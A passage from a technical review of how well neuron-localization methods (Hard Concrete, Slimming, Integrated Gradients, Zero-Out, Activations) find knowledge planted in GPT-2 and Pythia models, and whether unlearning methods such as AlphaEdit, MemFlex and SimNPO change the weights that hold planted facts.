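The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. As a result, $g_i$ is often exactly 0, which turns the neuron fully off, or exactly 1, which leaves it fully on. The temperature $\beta$ controls how often this happens. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $m_i = 1$, the neuron is fully off in 23 percent of draws and fully on in another 23 percent. If training raises $m_i$ to 20, the neuron is fully on in about 86 percent of draws and fully off in fewer than 2 percent. As $\beta$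 approaches zero, the draws become all-or-nothing and the gradient disappears.

The probability that $g_i$ is above zero has a simple form, so training can minimize

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\sum_i \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log m_i - \beta\log\tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

with the model running on the masked activations. Louizos and colleagues trained the masks together with the network's weights in order to shrink the network. Chang and colleagues freeze the weights and train only the $m_i$. Their score for a neuron is $\text{sigmoid}(\log m_i)$, which equals $m_i/(1+m_i)$. They leave out the stretching and cutting at this stage, and for a ranking that is convenient, since cutting would give many neurons a score of exactly 0 and leave no way to order them.

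### Two neurons that can replace each other

The methods differ most when neurons are redundant. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 when at least one of neurons A and B is on, and 0.01 when both are off.

Zero-Out switches off A, and the probability stays at 0.99 because B is still active. It then restores A and switches off B, and the probability again stays at 0.99. Both neurons score 0. A third neuron that raises the probability from 0.97 to 0.99 would score 0.02 and rank above them, although the model can't produce the token unless A or B is active.

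A mask covers both neurons at once. With a penalty of 0.05 for each neuron that stays on, the options for A and B are:

| Neurons on | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

Training can switch off one of the two neurons but has to keep the other. This is a clear improvement on Zero-Out, but if the experimenters had planted the token in both neurons, a mask that kept only A would have missed half of the key. Slimming could do better because its mask values can be fractions. If the model needs only the two values to add up to 1, both would fall together from 1 to 0.5 and end with equal scores.

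Chang and colleagues suggest that the two mask methods do better in their tests because they mask many neurons at the same time, whereas the other methods consider each neuron individually. That describes Zero-Out well but Integrated Gradients only partly, because Integrated Gradients scales a whole layer together. If A and B are identical neurons in the same layer, completeness forces their scores to add up to 0.98, and each gets 0.49. If they are in different layers, and changing one doesn't affect the activation of the other, Integrated Gradients fails just as Zero-Out does. B keeps the probability at 0.99 while the method scales A's layer up from zero, so the gradient for A is zero all the way. INJ scatters its planted neurons over all the layers, so this kind of redundancy could well arise there.

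Integrated Gradients can also go wrong when neurons depend on each other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3. Their method gives all the credit to the input at 1, because that input limits the output along the whole path. A knockout would give both inputs equal scores, because setting either to zero brings the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between such answers as somewhat subjective.

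For the largest Pythia, training a mask adjusts 524,288 values to fit a single sentence. With that many, training might find a combination of neurons that produces the sentence in a way the intact model never does, much as an edit can succeed at a place where the fact was not stored. One could test this by training a mask for the same sentence on the model from before planting. If the loss fell far there too, a high mask value would be poor evidence that a neuron held the sentence.

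None of the five methods compares the target with any other text, so a neuron that the model needs for every English sentence can score highly.

### What each method costs

Chang and colleagues give approximate times for running the methods on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They used one RTX A6000 graphics card and one sequence with a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix.

| Method | Work for each sequence | Gradients | Settings to tune | Time |
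|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | One forward pass | No | None | 0.3 seconds |
| Slimming | Training a mask | Yes | Learning rate, training length, $\lambda$ | 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | Training a random mask | Yes | The same, plus $\beta$ and the starting value of $m_i$ | 1 minute |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 gradient steps for each layer and token | Yes | Number of steps | 43 minutes |
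| Zero-Out | One forward pass for each neuron | No | None | 8.5 hours |

Training a mask is much faster than calculating gradients along a path because one training step gives a gradient for every mask value in the model. Integrated Gradients handles each layer and each suffix token separately, so this sequence requires 20 × 32 × 48, or 30,720, gradient calculations. The method was much faster in its original setting, a 12-layer BERT model, where Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact for nine prompts with one missing word each.

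Zero-Out took 8.5 hours per sequence, even though the researchers processed many neurons in parallel. At that speed, the 500 Pythia sequences in their other benchmark, DEL, would have taken 177 days on the same card. They did not run Zero-Out on the 6.9-billion-parameter model in either benchmark, so its results cover only the three smaller models.

The mask methods take little compute but need tuning. Chang and colleagues set aside five sequences from each collection and chose the settings for each model by performance on those five. They report that both mask methods are sensitive to these choices. On INJ, the natural measure of performance is how many planted neurons the method finds. Somebody searching an ordinary model doesn't know the correct neurons in advance, so they would have to tune on something else, such as the results of switching neurons off. The settings seem to carry over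 to new sentences, at least in the smallest GPT-2, where scores hardly changed when the researchers added definitions from 2022 and 2023 without retuning.

### Choosing neurons by layer or across the whole model

Turning a ranking of neurons into a prediction requires a cutoff. Chang and colleagues take the top $k$ percent of neurons in each layer. The alternative is to rank all the neurons in the model together and take the top $k$ percent, which might select most of them from a few layers.

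The second option looks like the better match for INJ, because the experimenters draw the planted vectors from the whole model and some layers get more than others by chance. The smallest GPT-2 has 37 planted neurons in 12 layers, an average of about three per layer. Taking the top 0.1 percent of a layer's 3,072 neurons also gives three, so if a layer contains six planted neurons, even a perfect method can find only half of them. Averaged over random draws, this limits recall at 0.1 percent to around 78 percent for that model. The limit soon stops mattering as $k$ grows.

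Selecting neurons layer by layer usually worked better than ranking the whole model's neurons together. When Chang and colleagues used the global ranking, all the methods selected mostly from the bottom layers and almost nothing from the upper ones. With 0.1 percent of the vectors planted, recall at 0.1 percent for Integrated Gradients fell from 53.5 to 36.0 percent in the smallest GPT-2 and from 13.8 to 2.5 percent in GPT2-XL. Recall for Hard Concrete fell from 46.4 to 28.7 percent in the largest Pythia. But in the smallest GPT-2, recall rose from 58.9 to 62.7 percent for Slimming and from 54.1 to 57.4 percent for Zero-Out, perhaps because the global ranking removes the limit of three neurons per layer. Chang and colleagues describe the order of the methods as consistent under both rules.

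Dai and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients but found most of their knowledge neurons in the top layers of BERT, so the method alone doesn't explain the preference for bottom layers. They used a different model and task, and their threshold kept every neuron that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score for the prompt. *The Knowledge Microscope* also applies a threshold across all layers, so the number of selected neurons can vary between facts, and all of them can be in a single layer.

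Picking a fixed share from each layer means assuming that the knowledge is spread evenly through the model. This is roughly true in INJ, because the experimenters scattered the planted vectors at random, so the rule helps every method somewhat. If an ordinary model stored a fact mostly in two or three layers, most of the picks under the same rule would be in the wrong layers.

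## How well the methods find the planted weights

INJ scores a localization method by its recall at $k$, the share of the planted neurons that appear among the $k$ percent the method ranks highest in each layer. Chang and colleagues averaged this recall over their 156 sentences at three cutoffs. The cutoffs were 1, 2 and 5 percent of the neurons when 1 percent of the output vectors were planted, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent when 0.1 percent were planted. The table gives recall, in percent, at the smallest and largest cutoff for each planted share. A random ranking would have a recall about equal to the cutoff.

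| Coverage and cutoffs | Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, naming 1% / 5% | Hard Concrete | 49.5 / 87.4 | 29.7 / 48.1 | 34.3 / 72.1 | 36.8 / 76.4 |
| | Slimming | 48.1 / 80.7 | 19.3 / 41.1 | 37.0 / 61.5 | 39.9 / 66.5 |
| | Zero-Out | 24.9 / 53.8 | 4.1 / 13.7 | 10.6 / 21.4 | not run |
| | Integrated Gradients | 20.5 / 49.9 | 4.3 / 13.3 | 11.6 / 23.9 | 12.8 / 27.2 |
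| | Activations | 3.0 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 12.0 | 7.8 / 30.5 | 7.9 / 27.3 |
| 0.1%, naming 0.1% / 0.5% | Hard Concrete | 56.4 / 93.7 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 48.5 / 86.7 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| | Slimming | 58.9 / 94.4 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 48.3 / 73.9 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
| | Zero-Out | 54.1 / 90.9 | 14.3 / 31.9 | 16.5 / 26.6 | not run |
| | Integrated Gradients | 53.5 / 84.8 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 18.0 / 30.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| | Activations | 11.1 / 51.5 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 21.6 / 52.5 | 34.0 / 59.5 |

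Every method beat chance in every setting, though sometimes only slightly. In GPT-2 XL at 1 percent coverage, Activations found 2.1 percent of the planted neurons, compared with 1 percent for a random pick. The standard errors across sentences are all below 1.3 percentage points, so most of the gaps in the table are too large to be explained by the choice of sentences.

Larger models were not consistently harder for the methods. The two mask methods (Hard Concrete and Slimming) did worse at 1 percent coverage on GPT-2 XL than on either Pythia model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, slightly fewer than the 327,680 in Pythia 2.8B, so the number of candidates can't be the reason. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, while the Pythia models have 32, and the researchers tuned the mask methods separately for each model on only five sentences. Either the layer count or the tuning could explain the result, but the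 scores alone can't show which does.

### From recall to precision

A recall of 76.4 percent may sound as though most of the neurons on the list are correct. They aren't, because the list is five times as long as the answer key. Precision is the share of the named neurons that are really planted. If a model has $N$ neurons, a coverage of $c$ means that $cN$ of them are planted. A method with recall $R$ finds $RcN$ of these while naming $kN$ neurons in total, so

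$$\text{precision} = \frac{RcN}{kN} = \frac{R\,c}{k}$$

For Hard Concrete in the largest Pythia, with 1 percent coverage and a cutoff of 5 percent, precision is 76.4 × 1 / 5, or about 15 percent. The model has about 5,240 planted neurons. Hard Concrete selects roughly 26,200 neurons, including about 4,000 of the planted ones, so the other 22,200 are false positives. At a cutoff of 1 percent, the method selects as many neurons as were planted, so precision equals recall. Both are about 37 percent, which means the method misses nearly two-thirds of the planted neurons.

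The cutoff also limits precision. If 1 percent of the neurons are planted and a method must name 5 percent, even a perfect method can reach only 20 percent precision. Hard Concrete reaches 15 percent. Random picking has a precision of 1 percent at either cutoff, so Hard Concrete's list contains about 15 times as many planted neurons as a random list of the same length at the wide cutoff, and 37 times as many at the narrow one.

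The same arithmetic gives the share of planted neurons in each slice of the ranking. As Hard Concrete's list grows from 1 to 2 percent of each layer, its recall rises from 36.8 to 55.1 percent, so about 18 percent of the added neurons are planted. Only about 7 percent of the neurons added between 2 and 5 percent are planted. Planted neurons should become rarer further down a useful ranking, as they do here.

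The top picks from Activations are not always its most accurate. In the smallest GPT-2 at 0.1 percent coverage, about 11 percent of its top three picks per layer are planted, compared with 15 percent of the next three and 8 percent of the nine after that. A likely reason is that each layer has a few neurons that add long vectors to almost any text, so they would rank at the top whatever the sentence.

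Precision here measures only agreement with the answer key, so some of the 22,200 "errors" may be frozen neurons that the planted neurons depend on.

### The ranking and its exceptions

Chang and colleagues report that Hard Concrete does best, slightly ahead of Slimming. Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients follow, and Activations comes last. They report the same order on DEL, their knockout benchmark.

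Hard Concrete has higher recall than Slimming in 15 of the 24 comparisons (four models, two coverages and three cutoffs), lower recall in 8, and the same recall in one. "Slightly better" is a fair description of Hard Concrete on average, but Slimming is the better choice for a short list on the Pythia models at 1 percent coverage. There, Slimming finds more planted neurons when each method names 1 percent of the neurons, while Hard Concrete finds clearly more when each names 5 percent.

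The evidence for a gap between the mask methods and Integrated Gradients is much stronger. Chang and colleagues subtracted each sentence's recall under Integrated Gradients from its recall under a mask method, then tested whether the average difference was above zero. Pairing the scores this way keeps differences in sentence difficulty from obscuring the result.

They ran this test for all 24 settings. If two methods were equal, 24 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce at least one false positive about 71 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.002. At this threshold, Slimming passed all 24 tests and Hard Concrete passed 23, mostly with p-values below $10^{-10}$. Hard Concrete failed only in the smallest GPT-2 at 0.1 percent coverage and the tightest cutoff, where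 it scored 56.4 against 53.5 ($p = 0.006$).

These tests make it very likely that the gap would remain with other sentences of the same kind. They can't show whether it would remain in other models, because the sentences vary within each test and the model doesn't. The researchers also tested the mask methods only against Integrated Gradients, so the tests do not cover the order of the three weaker methods. That order changes from model to model. At 0.1 percent coverage, Activations beats Integrated Gradients at every cutoff on both Pythias:

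| Model | Method | Naming 0.1% | Naming 0.2% | Naming 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Activations | 21.6 | 34.6 | 52.5 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 18.0 | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| | Zero-Out | 16.5 | 21.1 | 26.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Activations | 34.0 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 29.3 | 34.4 | 39.6 |

In Pythia 2.8B, Activations beats Zero-Out and one other method, which makes it third of five. The differences at the wide cutoff are 20 points or more, with standard errors of about 1 point. Activations also leads both methods in Pythia 2.8B at 1 percent coverage when each names 5 percent of the neurons. It is the weakest method in the smallest GPT-2 and in most of the GPT-2 XL results, but not in the Pythias as a group. This matters in practice because Activations takes much less compute to run than Integrated Gradients.

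The mask methods still outperform this stronger method. In the largest Pythia model, at 0.1 percent coverage and the widest cutoff, Slimming scores 11.5 points higher than Activations, and Hard Concrete scores almost 23 points higher.

The ranking of Zero-Out and Integrated Gradients also changes from model to model. Zero-Out does better at all six combinations of coverage and cutoff in the smallest GPT-2, the two are nearly equal in GPT-2 XL at 1 percent coverage, and Integrated Gradients does better at all six combinations in Pythia 2.8B.

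More exceptions appear when the methods rank all the model's neurons together instead of layer by layer. In the smallest GPT-2 at 0.1 percent coverage, Zero-Out beats Hard Concrete at two of the three cutoffs, 57.4 to 51.2 and 81.7 to 77.4. In the largest Pythia at the same coverage, Slimming beats Hard Concrete at all three cutoffs, by 8 to 12 points. In GPT-2 XL at the tightest cutoff, however, Hard Concrete beats Slimming 49.8 to 18.1. The benchmark therefore supports dividing the five methods into two groups, with the mask methods nearly always on top, better than it supports ranking them individually.

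### Why lower coverage gives higher recall

Every method has higher recall at 0.1 percent coverage than at 1 percent. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the information is more concentrated in the planted weights and so easier to identify.

Take one layer and one token, and suppose that planting has to shift the layer's output by a vector $d$. Under plain gradient descent, each planted output vector moves in proportion to its neuron's activation $h_i$. If the changes $\delta_i$ together produce the whole shift, then

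$$\delta_i = \frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j^2}\,d, \qquad h_i\delta_i = \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}\,d$$

where the sums run over the planted neurons. With 100 equally active neurons, each provides one-hundredth of the shift. With 10, each provides one-tenth, and its vector has to change ten times as far. The frozen neurons contribute what they did before, so the planted ones stand out more against them. Real planting involves many tokens and layers, so the exact factor of ten won't carry over, but the direction of the effect should.

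High recall at low coverage also eases the worry that some planted neurons do nothing. In the smallest GPT-2, Slimming finds 94.4 percent of the 37 planted neurons when it selects 0.5 percent of each layer, so it misses about two per sentence. A neuron keeps a high mask value under Slimming only if turning it down would make the model recite the sentence less well, so most of the 37 probably contribute to the recitation.

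At 1 percent coverage, the same model has about 369 planted neurons, and Hard Concrete misses around 46 of them even when it selects 5 percent of the neurons in each layer. The model may hardly use these missed neurons for the sentence, or they may matter and the method failed to find them. An experimenter could check which is true by returning one planted vector at a time to its original value and measuring how much the loss rises.

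### Whether vector length gives the planted neurons away

The larger change per vector at low coverage could also make the planted vectors easy to identify by their length alone, without any method for finding knowledge. Adding a change of length $r$ at right angles to a vector of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The formula is a reasonable approximation for planted changes because two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A change one-tenth as long as the original vector makes it only 0.5 percent longer, while a change as long as the vector itself makes it 41 percent longer.

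The scores for Activations, which depend directly on the vector's length, fit this possibility. When coverage drops from 1 to 0.1 percent in the largest Pythia, the method's recall at the tightest cutoff rises from 7.9 to 34.0 percent, a factor of 4.3, compared with 2.3 for Integrated Gradients and 1.3 for Hard Concrete. In all four models, recall rises by a larger factor for Activations than for any other method. This is only suggestive, because a low starting recall can more easily grow by a large factor, and the planted neurons can also change activations in later layers.

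Some evidence suggests that length is not the main reason the mask methods succeed. In GPT-2 XL at 1 percent coverage and the tightest cutoff, Activations does barely better than chance, while Hard Concrete finds 29.7 percent of the planted neurons. If the planted vectors had been unusually long, Activations should have done better. Length alone also gives a neuron no advantage under a mask method, which favors a neuron only for lowering the loss on the sentence. But activations vary so much between neurons that the variation could hide a moderate difference in length, so this evidence is not conclusive.

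A length-only baseline would directly test the concern that planted neurons can be found from the length of $v_i$ alone. The experimenter would rank the neurons in each layer by that length, without showing the model any text, and calculate recall as usual. Recall near chance would remove the concern. If length alone found 40 percent of the planted neurons, the same recall from a localization method would not be evidence that the method finds knowledge. The only baseline Chang and colleagues report is random selection. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize LACUNA's planted weights, and it did little better than guessing. That result is weak evidence about INJ, however, because INJ trains a few whole vectors on a single sentence.

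Heavy training could leave traces other than length, so a second control would be useful. The experimenter could plant two sentences in the same copy of the model, each in its own random set of vectors, and run the methods on one of the sentences. Both sets would have been trained the same way, but only one would hold the target. A method that found both sets equally often would be detecting the training rather than the sentence.

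### Repeats with new sentences and newer models

Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment after adding definitions of things that became widely known in 2022 and 2023, for a total of 328 sentences. At the tightest cutoff, recall rose from 56.4 to 58.3 percent for Hard Concrete and from 58.9 to 59.2 for Slimming, fell from 53.5 to 53.3 for Integrated Gradients, and stayed at 11.1 for Activations. The larger set includes the original 156 sentences, which dampens any change in the average. Given the two averages, Hard Concrete must have scored about 60 percent on the 172 new sentences alone, so the result holds for text that played no part in tuning the method.

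The other repeat used the original sentences and drew a new random set of vectors for each. Scores changed by at most 1.5 points, and paired tests found no significant difference for any method. The lack of significance is reassuring because the differences were so small.

Both repeats used only the smallest GPT-2 at 0.1 percent coverage, and neither included Zero-Out. In that setting, at the tightest cutoff, Activations is clearly last and the other methods are close together. The repeats therefore can't show whether the wide gaps at 1 percent coverage, or the good results for Activations on the Pythias, would replicate.

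No known study has rerun the ranking on models from 2025 or 2026. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) cite the INJ results in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*. In their experiments on Google's Gemma, however, they try to suppress memorized openings of novels by adding vectors to the model's activations, without first locating the neurons responsible. LACUNA uses newer models, but Boglioni and colleagues used it to score unlearning methods, not these five localization methods.

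Chang and colleagues have released their code, with scripts for planting the sentences and running the methods on the same four models. Anyone rerunning the tests on a newer model would need to retune the mask methods and write new sentences, because training text from 2025 probably already includes the definitions from 2021 to 2023.

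## Whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the planted knowledge

INJ tests methods that only rank neurons, whereas unlearning methods change weights. Several of them first search for the weights to change. Boglioni and colleagues ran unlearning methods on the two LACUNA models, compared every weight before and after, and checked whether the weights that changed were the ones that held the knowledge about the people to be forgotten.

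### Scoring how each weight moved

LACUNA has three versions of each weight $\theta_i$: one from before planting, one from after planting and one from after unlearning. The changes between them are

$$\Delta^{\text{plant}}_i = \theta_i^{\text{planted}} - \theta_i^{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta^{\text{unl}}_i = \theta_i^{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_i^{\text{planted}}$$

The simplest score for a weight is the distance it moved during unlearning, $|\Delta^{\text{unl}}_i|$. The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn planted weight has a higher score than a randomly drawn weight from the rest, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two planted weights moved by 3 and 1 units, and two others by 2 and 0. The planted weight moved farther in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

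The planted weights here are the ones that hold the three groups in the forget set, about 15 percent of the eligible weights. The other weights include the 15 percent that hold facts about the people to retain, so a method loses points for changing those.

Some of the scores also use the direction of each weight's change. The product $-\Delta^{\text{plant}}_i\,\Delta^{\text{unl}}_i$ is positive when unlearning pushes a weight back against the change that planting made. Other scores subtract the movement that the same method causes in a control model with no knowledge planted in the masked weights, to remove changes the method would make anyway. Boglioni and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to combine all the scores, and tested it on weights it had not seen. They report the highest AUC that any of these scores gives for each method and kind of detail, so an unlucky choice of score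 can't explain a low result.

### The four unlearning methods

*AlphaEdit* (2024) builds on ROME and also changes feed-forward output matrices, replacing a matrix $V$ with $V + D$. It restricts $D$ so that other knowledge stays intact. If the activation pattern $k$ retrieves a fact worth keeping, $D$ must satisfy $Dk = 0$, so $(V + D)k = Vk$ and the output stays the same.

MemFlex chooses whole modules, such as weight matrices. For each module it calculates one gradient from the forget set, $g_f$, and one from the retain set, $g_r$. It selects the module if

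$$\cos(g_f, g_r) < \mu \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert g_f\rVert > \sigma$$

so that the forget set has a strong effect there, in a direction that differs enough from the retain set's. Boglioni and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.92. Training then changes only the selected modules.

SimNPO does no localization and can change every weight. Let $p$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of an unwanted answer. The loss for that answer is

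$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log p - \delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function. Training pushes $\log p$ down with a strength of $2/(1+e^{-\delta}p^{-\beta})$. With the settings that Boglioni and colleagues chose ($\beta = 10$, $\delta = 1.5$), the strength is 1.46 when $p$ is 0.95 and only 0.009 when $p$ is 0.5. The method therefore pushes hard on answers the model still remembers and almost stops once it is unsure of them. A second term in the loss trains the model on the retain set.

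Boglioni and colleagues use OracleGrad as the comparison method. They give it the mask of planted weights, and it changes only those weights. It uses Gradient Difference, an old and simple objective that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

All four methods were tuned separately for each model size, using data about people outside the test. The forget and retain sets always cover different kinds of detail, because in early trials some methods were poor at removing details when the kinds matched. This makes the task easier, since a method that has to remove some email addresses and keep some phone numbers could do well by making the model worse at email addresses in general.

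### Forgetting with an AUC of one half

The table shows exact memorization on the forget set after unlearning. Exact memorization is the percentage of answer tokens that the model still ranks first when given the correct preceding tokens, so lower is better. The last row for each model gives the range of AUCs over the four kinds of detail.

| Model | Detail | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | OracleGrad |
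|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Email address | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| | Phone number | 39.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| | Birth city | 56.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| | Driver's licence | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | AUC | 0.500 | 0.500–0.501 | 0.515–0.516 | 0.913–0.915 |
| 7B | Email address | 37.1 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| | Phone number | 29.5 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| | Birth city | 46.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
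| | Driver's licence | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| | AUC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.512–0.516 | 0.910–0.911 |

Ranking the methods by AUC gives roughly the same order as ranking them by forgetting for email addresses in the smaller model, but not elsewhere. In the larger model, MemFlex has an AUC of 0.500 yet removes email addresses exactly as well as OracleGrad. SimNPO removes phone numbers better than OracleGrad in both models. A method can evidently stop a model from giving an answer without concentrating its changes on the weights that hold it.

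OracleGrad has a clearer advantage in side effects. It keeps exact memorization on the retain set at 100 percent in all eight settings. MemFlex keeps it at 96.9 percent or higher, but the probability of the full correct answer falls to between 0 and 34 percent. The correct tokens still rank first, but with much lower probability. AlphaEdit badly damages retained details. When Boglioni and colleagues tuned it, stronger settings lowered its forget and retain scores almost equally.

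SimNPO keeps the retained details well in most settings, but in the larger model it lowers scores on MMLU exam questions by 25 to 31 points. OracleGrad lowers them by at most 1.5 points. In the smaller model, SimNPO lowers them by at most 2.9 points. The changes on HellaSwag and ARC are all multiples of 2 points, as they would be with a sample of 50 questions, so small differences on those tests mean little.

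OracleGrad cannot change an unplanted weight, but its AUC is still below 1. If a share $f$ of the planted weights moves and no other weight does, the AUC based on distance is $f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)$, because each planted weight that stays still ties with the unplanted weights. An AUC of 0.915 means that at most 83 percent of the planted weights moved. Rounding is one possible reason the rest stayed still, since very small updates are lost when weights are stored with limited precision.

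### How the test produces scores near 0.5

SimNPO updates weights without trying to locate the planted ones, so its low AUC does not indicate a failed attempt to locate them. A weight's gradient is its input activation times the gradient at its output, and neither factor depends directly on whether that weight was trainable during planting. Training on a forget answer therefore changes weights throughout the matrix, even if planting that answer changed only a few scattered weights.

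The small excess over 0.5 is probably not a sign of localization either. Boglioni and colleagues also calculated an AUC that counts the weights of all six groups as targets, and for email addresses in the smaller model SimNPO scored 0.519. Suppose SimNPO treats the forget weights and the retain weights alike. Of the weights outside the forget mask, 15 in 85 belong to the retain groups and 70 in 85 to no group, so the AUC for the forget mask should be

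$$\tfrac{15}{85}\times 0.5 + \tfrac{70}{85}\times 0.519 \approx 0.516$$

The reported value is 0.515. The same calculation comes within about 0.002 of the reported value in each of the eight settings. SimNPO's weight changes seem to weakly indicate where any facts were planted, but not which people it had to forget.

The scoring itself may create that trace. Several of the scores contain $\Delta^{\text{plant}}_i$, which is likely to be larger for weights that received planted text. If so, adding random noise to every weight could produce an AUC slightly above 0.5. Scoring a randomly perturbed model would show how much of the 0.015 comes from the scoring.

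MemFlex has the same problem as a method that ranks whole neurons. LACUNA scatters the planted weights at random, so every module holds a similar share of them. If a method changes every weight in 10 of 100 equally sized modules by the same amount, the AUC is about 0.5 whichever modules it picks. Even if it changed only the planted weights in those 10 modules, the AUC would be 0.55, because the other 90 percent of the planted weights would not change.

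AlphaEdit has the same ceiling, since it changes one matrix in each of five layers. It also can't easily follow a scattered mask within a matrix. A ROME edit for one fact changes each weight by the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so it can't skip a random 85 percent of the entries. Boglioni and colleagues also scored AlphaEdit and MemFlex within only the components each can edit, and the precision was no better. This check removes the ceiling, but the target is still a random scatter of single weights.

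For AlphaEdit, Boglioni and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 based on earlier findings about early and middle layers, without running causal tracing or any other localization method on their own models. They used the same five layers in a 16-layer model and a 32-layer model. The AlphaEdit result is therefore not evidence about whether causal tracing can find planted knowledge.

The AUC measures where unlearning changes the weights. This depends on which weights a localization method selects, how finely it can select them, and how the later training spreads its updates. LACUNA has no correct module for MemFlex to choose. It would have one if it were built with the masks of whole neurons and attention heads that Boglioni and colleagues also tried.

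### Bringing the forgotten details back

If unlearning only hides a detail, further training may bring it back. Boglioni and colleagues tested this by repeating the question-and-answer training on other invented people whom the model had memorized but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They prompted the model up to 200 times for the details of the 100 people it should have forgotten, and counted a person as leaked if the correct detail appeared at least once.

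AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the email addresses of a large share of the people, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that precise changes erase knowledge, while imprecise ones only obscure it. The results for other personal details support this less. SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, even though its AUC was about 0.51 and OracleGrad's was 0.91. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, an exception that Boglioni and colleagues leave to future work to explain. The larger model leaked much less overall, which may mean only that the attack was too weak for it.

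The exceptions matter because the numbers are hard to guess, whereas the model gets 200 chances to guess an email address built from a name. A model with only a 0.35 percent chance of producing the address on each of 200 independent attempts would still leak it about half the time. A model that never learned about these people might also leak some addresses under the same rule, so its leakage rate would be a useful baseline.

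The methods also differ in how much knowledge remains before the attack. In the smaller model, AlphaEdit leaves 63.2 percent exact memorization of email addresses, so many of the details counted as leaked were never removed. SimNPO leaves 17.7 percent and OracleGrad 1.6 percent, which could account for part of the gap in leakage between them. LACUNA compares only the final models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this problem by saving a copy of the model after every epoch (one pass through the training data), attacking each copy, and comparing methods at points where the models had forgotten equal amounts.

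There are also ways to make forgetting last without locating the stored knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that further training quickly undoes standard unlearning, but that the knowledge returns much more slowly if a new model with random initial weights is first trained to imitate the unlearned one. The new model inherits none of the old weights, so whatever unlearning failed to remove from them can't carry over directly.

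Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give evidence that the choice of weights affects how much unlearned knowledge returns. They scored each unlearned model by whether its changes fell on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, judged by each weight's size and the activation of its input. Across 30 unlearned models, those with higher scores tended to recover less knowledge (rank correlation −0.78). The total distance the weights had moved was more weakly correlated with recovery (−0.36).

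Their explanation is that a change to a weight survives later training on other text if the weight's input is zero on that text, because its gradient is then also zero. This does not depend on where the model stored the fact. It would not explain OracleGrad's results, since LACUNA chose its planted weights at random and not for their activations. But it does mean that an update can last because later training has little effect on the updated weights, whether or not the update removed the original memory.

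### Unlearning in neurons that never held the facts

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied the same unlearning objective to the right weights and to an equal number of wrong ones, a comparison that LACUNA lacks. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, with 10 percent to forget and 90 percent to retain. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

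They first trained each model on the retain set alone, updating all its weights. The resulting model had never seen the forget set, which is what perfect unlearning should produce. Next they picked 10 percent of the feed-forward output vectors at random, froze everything else, and trained these vectors on the forget set. Finally they ran unlearning twice from this model, once updating only the planted vectors (the Oracle condition) and once updating only a different 10 percent from outside the planted region (the Random condition).

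A single score after unlearning can mislead, because a method can nearly always forget more by retaining less. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention. Their basic measure, extraction strength, is higher when a model needs less of an answer before it can complete the rest. A model that needs the first 3 of 10 tokens scores about 0.7. They mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in 21 proportions and plotted retention against forgetting for each mixture. The area under the resulting curve is larger when the model can forget more for the same loss of retained answers.

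They repeated this with five random seeds and four unlearning objectives. WGA lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, giving more weight to tokens the model predicts with high confidence. NPO, which SimNPO is based on, lowers that probability relative to the original model. DPO trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know", and RMU scrambles the model's internal vectors for the forget set.

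| Objective | Llama, Random | Llama, Oracle | OLMo, Random | OLMo, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

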